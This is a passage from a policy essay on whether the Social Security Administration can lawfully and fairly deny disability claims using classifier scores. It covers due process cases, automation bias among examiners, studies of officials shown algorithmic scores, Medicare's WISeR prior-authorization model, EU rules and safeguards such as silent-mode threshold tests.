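Eldridge and the New Yorkers were already receiving benefits when the government cut them off. Most people whose claims are screened are applying for the first time, and their constitutional position is less certain. A section of the Social Security Administration's staff manual, *DI 40515.001 Due Process* (2010), describes a person's interest in *continuing* to receive benefits as property. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), a dispute over farm loans, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that it had never held that applicants have a protected claim to benefits. The U.S. Department of Justice later relied on the case to argue that farmers had no property interest in the chance to apply for a loan deferral.

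The remark left the question open, and several lower courts have sided with applicants. In *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009), a veteran claimed disability benefits on a file that contained an improperly altered medical record. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that he had a right to fair procedures and, as FindLaw's *Cushman v. Shinseki, No. 08-7129* (2009) summarizes, that the tainted evidence had violated that right. In a dispute over help with heating bills, another appeals court found letters inadequate because they didn't explain how the state had calculated the benefit, according to Past Paper Hero's *Kapps v. Wing, 404 F.3d 105 (2005)*.

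The Supreme Court's 1972 description of *Goldberg*, quoted in *Watson v. U.S. Department of Housing & Urban Development*, helps applicants. The Court noted that the New York recipients hadn't yet shown they were eligible either, but had a right to a hearing where they could try. *Perales* also treated due process as applying to an applicant's hearing.

Whatever the Constitution requires, the Social Security Act lets disability applicants take a denial to a fresh hearing. According to the Social Security Administration's *DI 26530.001 General* (2000), the law also requires every unfavorable notice to discuss the evidence and give the reasons in understandable language. The constitutional question would matter most if Congress repealed some of these protections or authorized the agency to deny claims based on a score.

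### One thin file, decided twice

Walter, another invented claimant, applies for SSI at 56. He left school after tenth grade and worked as a roofer for thirty years, but stopped because he can't climb a ladder without gasping. He has no health insurance, so his only medical records are from two emergency-room visits. Both times, a doctor treated his cough, recorded a normal oxygen level at rest and sent him home.

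Suppose the agency denies every claim with less than a 10% estimated chance of allowance. Walter's file has two short visits and mostly normal readings, and the classifier estimates his chance at 6%. He gets a letter stating that the evidence doesn't show he is disabled. That is accurate, but the letter doesn't tell him he needs a breathing test. If he gives up, the agency records another unappealed denial, and the next version of the model may learn from it that people like Walter aren't disabled.

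Suppose an examiner opens the same file and sees that nobody has tested Walter's breathing. She phones him to ask how far he can walk and what happens on stairs, then has the DDS pay for an examination with a breathing test. In the first second, he blows out about 60% of the air expected for a man of his age and height, which is abnormal but doesn't match a listing. The medical consultant concludes that Walter can lift twenty pounds but can't do heavy work or work on roofs. Under the medical-vocational guidelines, a person over 55 with limited schooling, no transferable skills and a capacity for only light work is disabled, so SSA allows the claim at step 5.

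The evidence that decided Walter's claim didn't exist until someone ordered the test, so more accurate software couldn't have found it in the file. An overworked examiner might also have denied him based on the two emergency visits alone. The task force points out that nobody knows how many claims fail because the file contains no positive evidence. Software could help by suggesting the test, but that would lead to more work on the claim rather than a denial.

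Pain is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that no test measures it reliably. Once medical findings show an impairment that could cause pain, the decision maker has to work out how much the pain limits the claimant. Doctors who had met Perales disagreed about whether he was exaggerating. *Eldridge* assumed that such disputes were uncommon in disability cases, but many claims now reach steps 4 and 5, where a claimant's account of a normal day can matter a great deal. A language model could ask Carl how long he stands at the sink before he has to sit down, but there is no reliable record of correct decisions to test whether it judges his reply well.

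Claimants also need reasons they can answer. In the earlier scoring example, the words "back pain" lowered Carl's score because most claimants who had used them lost their claims. If his denial letter gave this reason, he would have no way to answer it, because he does have back pain and can't do anything about the other claimants. But if an examiner found that he can stand for six hours, he could send in his foot specialist's report to show that the finding is wrong.

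In *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare*, an appeals court found a due process problem because a judge had relied heavily on a doctor's report that the claimant had no opportunity to rebut. Denying a claim based on a secret score would raise the same problem.

Some denials need less judgment than this. Krent (2019) argues in *Compression and Rationalization* that people need the most procedural protection when they dispute facts with an agency, and less when they dispute law or policy. His examples include property taxes that a state sets by formula, which leave a hearing officer little to decide. By the same logic, a computer can add up an SSDI applicant's work credits and issue a denial if there are too few. The rule is the same for everyone, and an applicant who sees that a year of wages is missing can send in the pay stubs, but Walter's breathing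 can't be assessed by adding up records in this way.

### Weighing a denial by score

The first *Eldridge* factor, the private interest at stake, favors Walter more than it favored Eldridge. SSI is for people with very little money, so losing it is closer to losing welfare, as in *Goldberg*. Even if Walter later receives back pay, he can't use it to buy food while he waits for a reconsideration and a hearing, which often takes more than a year.

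On the second factor, the *Eldridge* opinion relied on safeguards that denying claims by score would remove. A physician and a trained examiner studied the evidence, and the agency told the beneficiary its reasons and let him respond before the final decision. But the Court also wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." If a classifier made fewer errors than people across all low-scoring claims, the government could argue that one neglected claim, such as Walter's, doesn't make the procedure unconstitutional.

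We can roughly estimate the third factor. Suppose SSA denied the lowest-scoring fifth of 2.1 million claims, or 420,000, and 5% of those claims, or 21,000, deserved allowance. Examiners would have allowed half of those 21,000. The table uses the earlier SSDI estimates of $760 for a decision, $131,000 for the average harm of a wrong denial and $355,000 for a wrong allowance.

| Effect of denying by score | Claims | Value |
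|---|---|---|
| Reviews saved | 420,000 | $319 million gained |
| Additional wrong denials | 10,500 | $1.38 billion lost |
| Wrong allowances avoided, if examiners would have allowed 1% of the undeserving claims | 3,990 | $1.42 billion gained |

Denying by score loses about $1.1 billion if the last row is left out and gains about $360 million if it is included. The result depends on three error rates that nobody has measured for low-scoring claims, so the calculation can neither justify replacing examiners nor rule it out. Anyone who defends human decisions on cost alone could lose the argument once those rates are known.

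### Why denying differs from allowing

A classifier could be good enough to allow some claims and still be unfit to deny any. To allow Ruth's claim, SSA needs one well-documented fact, that she has ALS. To deny Walter's properly, it has to rule out every way he could qualify: each relevant listing, anything equally severe, the combined effect of all his impairments, and the chance that his age and schooling leave him no other work. If evidence is missing, Ruth's claim stays unproved until the records arrive, but denying claims by score would make missing evidence a reason for denial.

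The agency also has more trouble checking for mistakes among claims that are not flagged. It can have doctors audit flagged claims against the medical evidence that made them look strong. For low-scoring claims, a model could appear perfectly calibrated at 5% because the agency had counted eligible people who never appealed as correctly denied.

The right to appeal to a person would not protect every claimant whom software wrongly denies, because many people who lose never reach the hearing. If 37% of the 10,500 additional claimants gave up, as in Meseguer's data, about 3,900 deserving people a year would drop out without anyone having read their files. *Eldridge* gives some support to letting software make the first decision if a person hears the appeal, because the Court accepted a limited procedure at first in exchange for a full hearing later.

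### Idaho and Arkansas

When a formula cut disability care in Idaho, courts demanded an explanation for the cuts and a reliable formula. The state's Medicaid program used the formula to set individual budgets for home services for adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply in 2011, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court in 2015 upheld an order protecting people whose notices hadn't explained why their budgets fell. In 2016, the trial court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records while building the formula, because they contained errors or didn't make sense.

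Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home help people with physical disabilities needed. The state then switched to an algorithm, and some people lost a large part of their weekly help. Lawsuits uncovered coding mistakes, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system. In 2018, a trial judge blocked the system because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice.

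The courts required understandable reasons, a formula that worked and a lawful process for adopting it, but neither ruled that a person must decide every case. Both cases also involved people losing care they already had, so the courts didn't have to decide what applicants are owed. The cases are better evidence against secret or careless formulas than for a general right to a human decision. But the Idaho court treated bad data as a constitutional problem, not just a technical one, so its ruling would be a problem for any agency that denied claims with a model trained on unappealed denials.

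### What legal scholars disagree about

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), Jerry Mashaw described three ideas of what makes the disability program's decisions just. An agency can aim to apply the rules accurately at a reasonable cost, to serve each client as a professional would, or to give each person a fair hearing about what they deserve. Mashaw thought the first could be a respectable form of justice in so large a program, provided the agency controlled its own quality. An agency could use a good deal of software under that standard. But in 1976 he had criticized *Eldridge* for a calculation that left out values such as dignity. The table above likewise gives no value to Walter's chance to be heard.

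In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron warned that programmers can accidentally change policy when they translate rules into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, contained hundreds of incorrect rules. Her remedies include testing the software, recording how it reached each decision, and requiring hearing officers to explain any reliance on it. These would help Carl if a program had misapplied a rule about past work. They help less with a learned score, which may be calculated correctly and still contain no information specific to him.

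In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that people have, or should have, a general right to a human decision. He argues that human reasoning is often opaque too, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision is a better goal. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reach a similar view from administrative law in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argue that machine learning can satisfy the *Eldridge* test if it reduces errors, and that agencies can validate an algorithm openly before they use it.

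These arguments are strong where an agency can find out whether the machine was right. A weather forecast is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. SSA can't check its scores this way for people like Walter unless it finds them, gets their lungs tested and has experts decide their claims. Until it does, SSA can't show that it has respected Huq's proposed right in a low-scoring disability claim, and Coglianese and Lehr's condition hasn't been met.

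### The rules in the European Union

European law comes closer to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can make exceptions with suitable safeguards. Germany's social code, for example, lets a computer issue a benefit decision when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Walter's missing breathing test would be such a reason. Automated decisions that use health data also need either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the person's rights.

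An agency can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organization draws strongly on it. A benefits agency could fall under this ruling if an examiner routinely denied claims because of low scores. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

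Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of these systems and gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on one significantly and adversely affects them. The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A claimant refused benefits in late 2026 would therefore have a more reliable legal basis for a challenge in the GDPR.

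Article 22 applies whether a benefit is granted or refused, so granting one automatically also needs a legal basis. The AI Act's right to an explanation, however, depends on whether the decision harms the person. That test suits disability claims better, because Ruth is unlikely to need protection from a decision to grant her benefits.

### If people are slow and inconsistent

Removing the examiner does not by itself solve the slowness or the inconsistency of human decisions, which are separate problems. A human decision can take most of a year, and two judges may decide the same claim in opposite ways, so a defender of automation can fairly ask why Walter should have a right to one.

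Much of the delay comes from collecting evidence. Krent attributes much of the wait for hearings to medical records that claimants gather after the DDS has denied their claims, and to the time judges need to assess those records. Claimants submit new evidence in at least a quarter of hearing cases. A quick denial based on little evidence would leave the rest to be collected later, at a more expensive stage. It would shorten the initial queue, but denied claimants who didn't give up would lengthen the next one.

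Krent would keep people in charge but, because their decisions are inconsistent, would assign each question to the person best able to answer it. Judges would defer to the medical experts' reading of the records and concentrate on facts that depend on testimony. He concedes that the change isn't feasible yet, partly because the evidence is so hard to obtain early.

A classifier would be more consistent than examiners, since a fixed model can give the same file the same score every time. But if it undervalued claims with few records, it would deny every claimant like Walter, while inconsistent examiners allow some of them. In the 1970s, SSA faced complaints that vocational experts treated similar claimants differently, and it responded by publishing the guidelines that the Court approved in *Campbell*. The guidelines made one part of the decision uniform and left claimants free to argue that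 a rule didn't fit their case.

SSA's Appeals Council has used software in a similar way. According to Glaze and colleagues, its staff mapped about 2,000 possible types of decision and built a tool that took reviewers through the required questions. The data showed that nearly all errors were inadvertent, and that many probably came from shortcuts that usually worked. SSA could then train people on what they were missing. A later program, Insight, lets staff check a draft decision for about 30 kinds of quality problem, but a person still decides the case.

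The office also became faster, with completed cases per staff member rising 71%, from 94 in fiscal 2009 to 161 in fiscal 2017. Glaze and colleagues credit performance standards, reorganized work and better training, so the gain can't be attributed to AI. The figures also measure output, not accuracy, and Ray, one of the coauthors, had been an executive at the office. Still, they show that an office can work considerably faster while people keep making the decisions. Examiners who merely approved low scores would lose that advantage, because automation bias would lead them to sign off on the score for Walter's claim without deciding the claim themselves.

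To test the scores, SSA could draw a random sample of its lowest-scoring claims, complete the files and have a blinded expert panel decide them. It could then compare the panel's decisions with the scores and with the examiners' decisions. If the scores produced clearly fewer wrong denials than the examiners did, the case for letting software make some first decisions would be much stronger. But the panel could judge Walter's claim only after somebody had ordered his breathing test, and denying claims by score is meant to avoid that work.

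## Keeping human reviewers independent of the score

A human decision protects Walter only if the examiner reads his file and feels free to disagree with the software. If she notices that the screen didn't flag his claim, assumes it is weak and skips the breathing test, Walter is denied because of the score, even though a person signed the decision.

### What a missing flag means

The National Academy of Social Insurance task force warns that even when software looks only for reasons to allow a claim, an examiner may treat its failure to find any as a reason to deny.

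A missing flag is only weak evidence against a claim. In the report's first example, a missing flag at the high threshold lowers the chance that a claim is allowable from 36% to 32%. The drop is even smaller for conditions that the screen rarely flags. If 300 of the 1,000 claims involve back pain and 90 of those are allowable, a back-pain claim like Carl's starts with a 30% chance of being allowable. If the screen correctly flags three of the 90, the chance for an unflagged back-pain claim is still 29.3%.

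A screen with better coverage makes the inference more tempting. At the lower threshold in the same example, only 24% of unflagged claims are allowable. An examiner who noticed that unflagged claims usually fail would be right, but she would wrongly deny 190 people if she acted on it. She would also be counting the same evidence twice, because QDD's score comes almost entirely from the application she is already reviewing.

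Highlighted evidence causes a similar problem. The task force reports that one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, with around 80% of the material unstructured. Suppose a program highlights twelve pages of Carl's file but misses his foot specialist's report because the clinic faxed a poor copy. A busy examiner may read the twelve pages and conclude that nobody found anything wrong with his feet. A message such as "40 pages unreadable, no foot examination found" would give her something to follow up.

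### Agreeing under pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. The task force describes it as mostly unconscious and expects it to grow with time. Staff watch a new tool closely while testing it, then relax. If 95% of flags are right, an examiner has to check 20 of them, on average, to find one mistake, and after a few weeks the checking may feel pointless. A backlog adds to the temptation to skip the check, because every minute spent on it delays the next claim.

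The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that publishes guidance on managing AI risks, cautions that a human overseer shouldn't be relied on "simply by virtue of being human." In the passage the task force quotes, NIST says that people don't live up to what is expected of them as overseers without "significant procedural and cultural support." At a Disability Determination Services (DDS) office, that support might start with requiring the same paperwork to accept a classifier's flag as to reject it. If an examiner can accept a flag with one click but needs a supervisor's approval to reject it, the procedure favors agreement.

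A small pilot could underestimate how much scores influence examiners. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more strongly to an algorithm when it makes recommendations in a larger share of cases. The paper assumes this effect and does not measure it. But if it holds for examiners, each score would influence them less in a trial that showed scores on a tenth of claims than it would once every claim had one.

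### Experiments with officials who see scores

The evidence from real offices is less worrying than the theory. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether admissions officers at a selective US university followed the score they saw. They built two models with the same inputs but slightly different historical training data. The models were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the officers would see.

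When officers saw the more favorable of the two models' scores, the applicant's chance of admission did not rise meaningfully on average, even when the models disagreed substantially. This is good evidence that these officers weren't just copying the score. It doesn't show that the scores had no effect, since every application came with one. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university never used the score to advance or reject anyone automatically. A QDD flag, by contrast, changes who handles a claim and how soon.

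In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, comparing child-protection decisions made with and without an algorithm. Teams of about five workers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could choose to look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions.

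Children in the group with access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families overall. The workers did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool drew their attention to information it didn't use, such as recent changes in the family. Most of the gains came in the more complex cases. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate the comparison because an algorithm-only group was legally and practically impossible.

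This is encouraging for claims like Carl's, where the examiner can learn things the score leaves out. But the child-protection workers discussed each case as a group, and Grimon and Mills think that may have helped. An examiner using the 2025 authority to allow claims without a medical consultant has no such discussion.

Other research that Lee and colleagues review points in both directions:

| Setting | What happened |
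|---|---|
| Child-welfare hotline | Workers followed the tool less often when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval |
| Monitoring experiment | People were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations |
| Felony sentencing in Virginia | Scores influenced judges, who used them less over time |
| Pretrial release decisions | Giving judges a risk assessment had little overall effect |
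| Bail in Kentucky | Judges overrode the recommended default in favor of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants |

The Virginia result is evidence against the expectation that reliance on an algorithm always grows, and the Kentucky result shows that deciding independently of an algorithm isn't automatically fair. None of these studies involved disability examiners. SSA could use the admissions design by running two equally accurate versions of QDD and choosing at random which one flags each claim. If examiners allowed more of the claims that only one version would flag when those claims carried the flag, SSA would know that the flag, or the handling that comes with it, affected the decision.

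### Doctors who sign denials

Health insurance offers an extreme example of nominal review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to identify claims for denial in batches. Company doctors then signed the denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* also cites this figure. Cigna replied that the system covered routine, low-cost services and that the review came after treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from getting care. But a doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature added no medical judgment, although simple billing mismatches may need little.

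Since January 2026, Medicare patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. The program's rules require a human clinician to review any denial, according to questions and answers on the website of Warren County, New Jersey. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay.

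Much of what the public knows about the program comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Records the EFF released in September show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS chose these procedures because it suspected overuse, so a high denial rate doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong.

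In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 further pages. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. CMS told Virtix in March that providers had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters, and that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following program guidance. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter said that its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review.

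A patient can't tell from a blank letter whether a clinician read the file. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. One wound-care provider told HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, that denials cited evidence as missing when it was plainly in the records, and suspected that no one had reviewed the cases individually. This is one provider's account, and a hurried human reader could make the same mistakes. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF asks in its October analysis whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. CMS described the program before the release and didn't address that question.

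The companies' pay gives them a reason not to encourage overrides. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal, and EFF found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. Economy for Everyone reports that patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, appeal 11.5% of denials and win 80.7% of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on about nine of every 100 denials. After the largest quality penalty, it would still collect about 82% of the full amount.

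Unlike the contractors in Medicare's WISeR model, state disability examiners don't earn a share of the money saved by denials, so the main risk to their independence is workload. WISeR already makes a professional responsible for every denial, which is the rule many people want for disability claims. A useful version of that rule would also require records of how long each review took, which documents the reviewer opened and how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

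### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to hide the score from anyone deciding an unflagged claim. Removing the number from the screen isn't enough if the same examiner also handles flagged claims, because she will notice which ones lack a flag. A Disability Determination Services (DDS) office can avoid this by sending flagged claims to separate staff. The other examiners will know that none of their claims has a flag, but that won't make one claim look weaker than another.

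Examiners who can't see the score can't use it to reconsider before denying a strong claim. SSA could instead use the score after the decision and send denials of claims that scored just below the threshold to a second reviewer. Reviewing 10,000 of these a year would cost about $1.7 million if each review cost $168, the same as SSA's existing checks on finished allowances. Gathering missing evidence would add to that cost.

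A reduced-review or automatic screen also needs a random share of its flagged claims to go through full review, with the flag hidden from the reviewers. At QDD's fiscal 2020 volume, a 5% share would be about 7,400 claims. Using the earlier estimate of $760 per DDS decision, these reviews would cost at most $5.6 million a year, because some of the work would happen anyway. The people selected would wait longer than other flagged claimants, so the DDS should keep them near the front of the queue. The reviews would also provide outcomes that the flag hadn't influenced, which could be used for retraining. The sample size determines how small an error rate the reviews can rule out.

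Protecting time per file costs far more. An extra half hour on each of the 1.95 million cases that QDD didn't flag in fiscal 2020 would take about 976,000 hours. That is a year's work for roughly 470 full-time workers, or 3.7% of the DDS staffing in SSA's fiscal 2027 budget request. An agency could concentrate the time on thin files and files with conflicting evidence, where it is most likely to change the result. A strict minimum per file would be easy to evade, since an examiner can leave a file open while doing something else. Checking for implausibly quick denials would at least catch anything close to Cigna's 1.2 seconds, though staff may reasonably object to having every click timed. It costs less to follow the task force's advice that performance measures shouldn't discourage adjudicators from weighing factors that are hard to quantify, especially when evidence is sparse. If an examiner's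 rating depends only on how many claims she closes, ordering Walter's test hurts her rating.

Retraining protects against scores that were right until medicine or policy changed. In 2019, US regulators approved a drug combination that greatly improved the health of many people with cystic fibrosis, but a classifier trained on older claims would still treat the name of the disease as strong evidence for allowance. In June 2024, SSA shortened the work history it considers at step 4, when it decides whether a claimant can do past work, from 15 years to five. Someone whose only desk job ended eight years ago might have been denied at step 4 under the old rule but can now get to step 5. A model trained on earlier denials would score that person's claim too low.

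Retraining can't fix the score on the day the rule changes, because new outcomes take months to accumulate. Until the model is retrained, SSA could stop relying on flags for the affected conditions and send those claims through ordinary review. SSA also has to be careful about the new training data, because if examiners have been denying claims for lack of a flag, that data will make those claims look even weaker.

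### A jump at the threshold

SSA can look for the score's influence on examiners in data it already holds. A claim that scores 0.899 is almost as strong as one that scores 0.901. If the threshold is 0.90 and examiners judge claims on their evidence, the denial rate should rise gradually as scores fall, with no sudden change at 0.90.

In this invented example, the DDS first runs the screen in silent mode and then lets examiners see the flags:

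| Score | Denied in silent mode | Denied with flags visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 to 0.94 (flagged) | 10% | 7% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 (flagged) | 12% | 9% |
| 0.88 to 0.90 (not flagged) | 14% | 24% |
| 0.86 to 0.88 (not flagged) | 16% | 26% |

In silent mode, the denial rate rises by two percentage points from each band to the next. With the flags visible, it jumps by 15 points at the threshold, from 9% to 24%. The extra 13 points arise because examiners deny flagged claims three points less often than in silent mode, and unflagged claims ten points more often. If 500 claims a year score between 0.88 and 0.90, about 50 people in that band are denied because their claims had no flag.

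The silent-mode column is needed to tell the two changes apart. Without it, the same jump could mean that examiners were approving flagged claims with little scrutiny and treating the others normally, which would need a different remedy.

Chance can also produce a jump. With 500 claims in each band, a gap of more than about five points between 9% and 24% bands would be hard to explain by chance. With 50 in each, chance could produce a gap of around 14 points, so a small state would need to combine several years of data. Part of a real jump might also come from who decides the claim, because DDSs assign flagged claims to adjudicators experienced in priority cases. SSA could separate the effect of the flag from that of the adjudicator by keeping the assignments the same and hiding the flag on a random half of the flagged claims.

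This test is easy to run, but it detects only influence that changes abruptly at the threshold. If examiners could see the scores themselves, they might judge claims gradually more harshly the lower the score, and the chart would look smooth. Comparing the whole curve with the silent-mode results would reveal this gradual influence.

### What to tell claimants

The Social Security Administration's *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)*, a federal catalog entry updated in May 2026, classifies the data behind the agency's claim screening as non-public because the information "can give an unfair advantage to individuals who obtain" it. The entry covers both QDD and Compassionate Allowances.

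How serious the threat is depends on what a claimant gains from a flag. If a flag only gives the claim priority, someone who typed "riluzole" into the form just to raise the score would probably be denied quickly once the examiner saw the medical records, and could be prosecuted for lying. If a flag leads to automatic allowance, a successful trick could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. As the agency removes people from the decision, it therefore has more reason to keep the software's workings secret, but claimants also have more need to know them.

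Some "gaming" would make the screen more accurate. Elena, who has a narrowed spinal canal, is better off writing "lumbar stenosis" than "back pain" if she knows the diagnosis. A representative who files hundreds of claims may work out which words help even if SSA publishes nothing, which puts people without representatives at a disadvantage. SSA could reduce that disadvantage, without revealing the classifier's weights, by telling everyone to list exact diagnoses, medicines, tests and operations. This would help honest applicants most.

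Publishing every weight would be harder to justify, because companies could tune applications to the model. But SSA could publish how often flagged claims succeed, which groups the screen misses and whether denials jump at the threshold, since those figures wouldn't help anyone fake a claim. Independent evaluators could examine the weights and exact thresholds under a confidentiality agreement. The task force recommends independent evaluation and suggests that SSA explain on its website when and how it uses AI. The agency running WISeR disclosed little at the start, so EFF had to sue for records about testing and audits. According to EFF's case page, the AI's training data is still unknown.

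Disclosure matters most to a claimant when the score may have affected a denial. If Carl's examiner saw his score, Carl should be able to find that out and challenge any mistake in the information behind it. The score matters much less to his appeal if nobody who decided his claim could see it. Sending every applicant a notice about flags might do harm. Denise, who never appealed her denial, could easily take "not selected for quick processing" as a sign that she had no chance. Any notice should say plainly that most successful claims never get a flag.

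### Federal rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies have had general rules for consequential uses of AI since 2024. The Biden administration's rules covered "rights-impacting" systems and, according to the task force, required agencies to assess the quality of their data and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced them with memorandum M-25-21, which uses the term "high-impact AI." A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

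For high-impact uses, the memo requires agencies to:

- test the system before deployment and prepare for risks
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- give affected people a chance to appeal where appropriate
- seek feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They are supposed to stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The rules cover most of the safeguards above in general terms, but they don't require SSA to hide scores from examiners, reserve a set amount of time for each file or look for a jump at the threshold.

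SSA's 2024 inventory of AI uses predates the memo, so it can't show whether SSA has met the new requirements for QDD or PATH. Automatic allowance would almost certainly count as high-impact, because the score would determine the award. A reduced-review screen probably would too. SSA could argue that QDD falls outside the definition, since its flag determines a claim's place in the queue and a person decides whether to pay. That argument would fail if examiners were denying claims for lacking a flag, and SSA would need to monitor their decisions to know whether this was happening.
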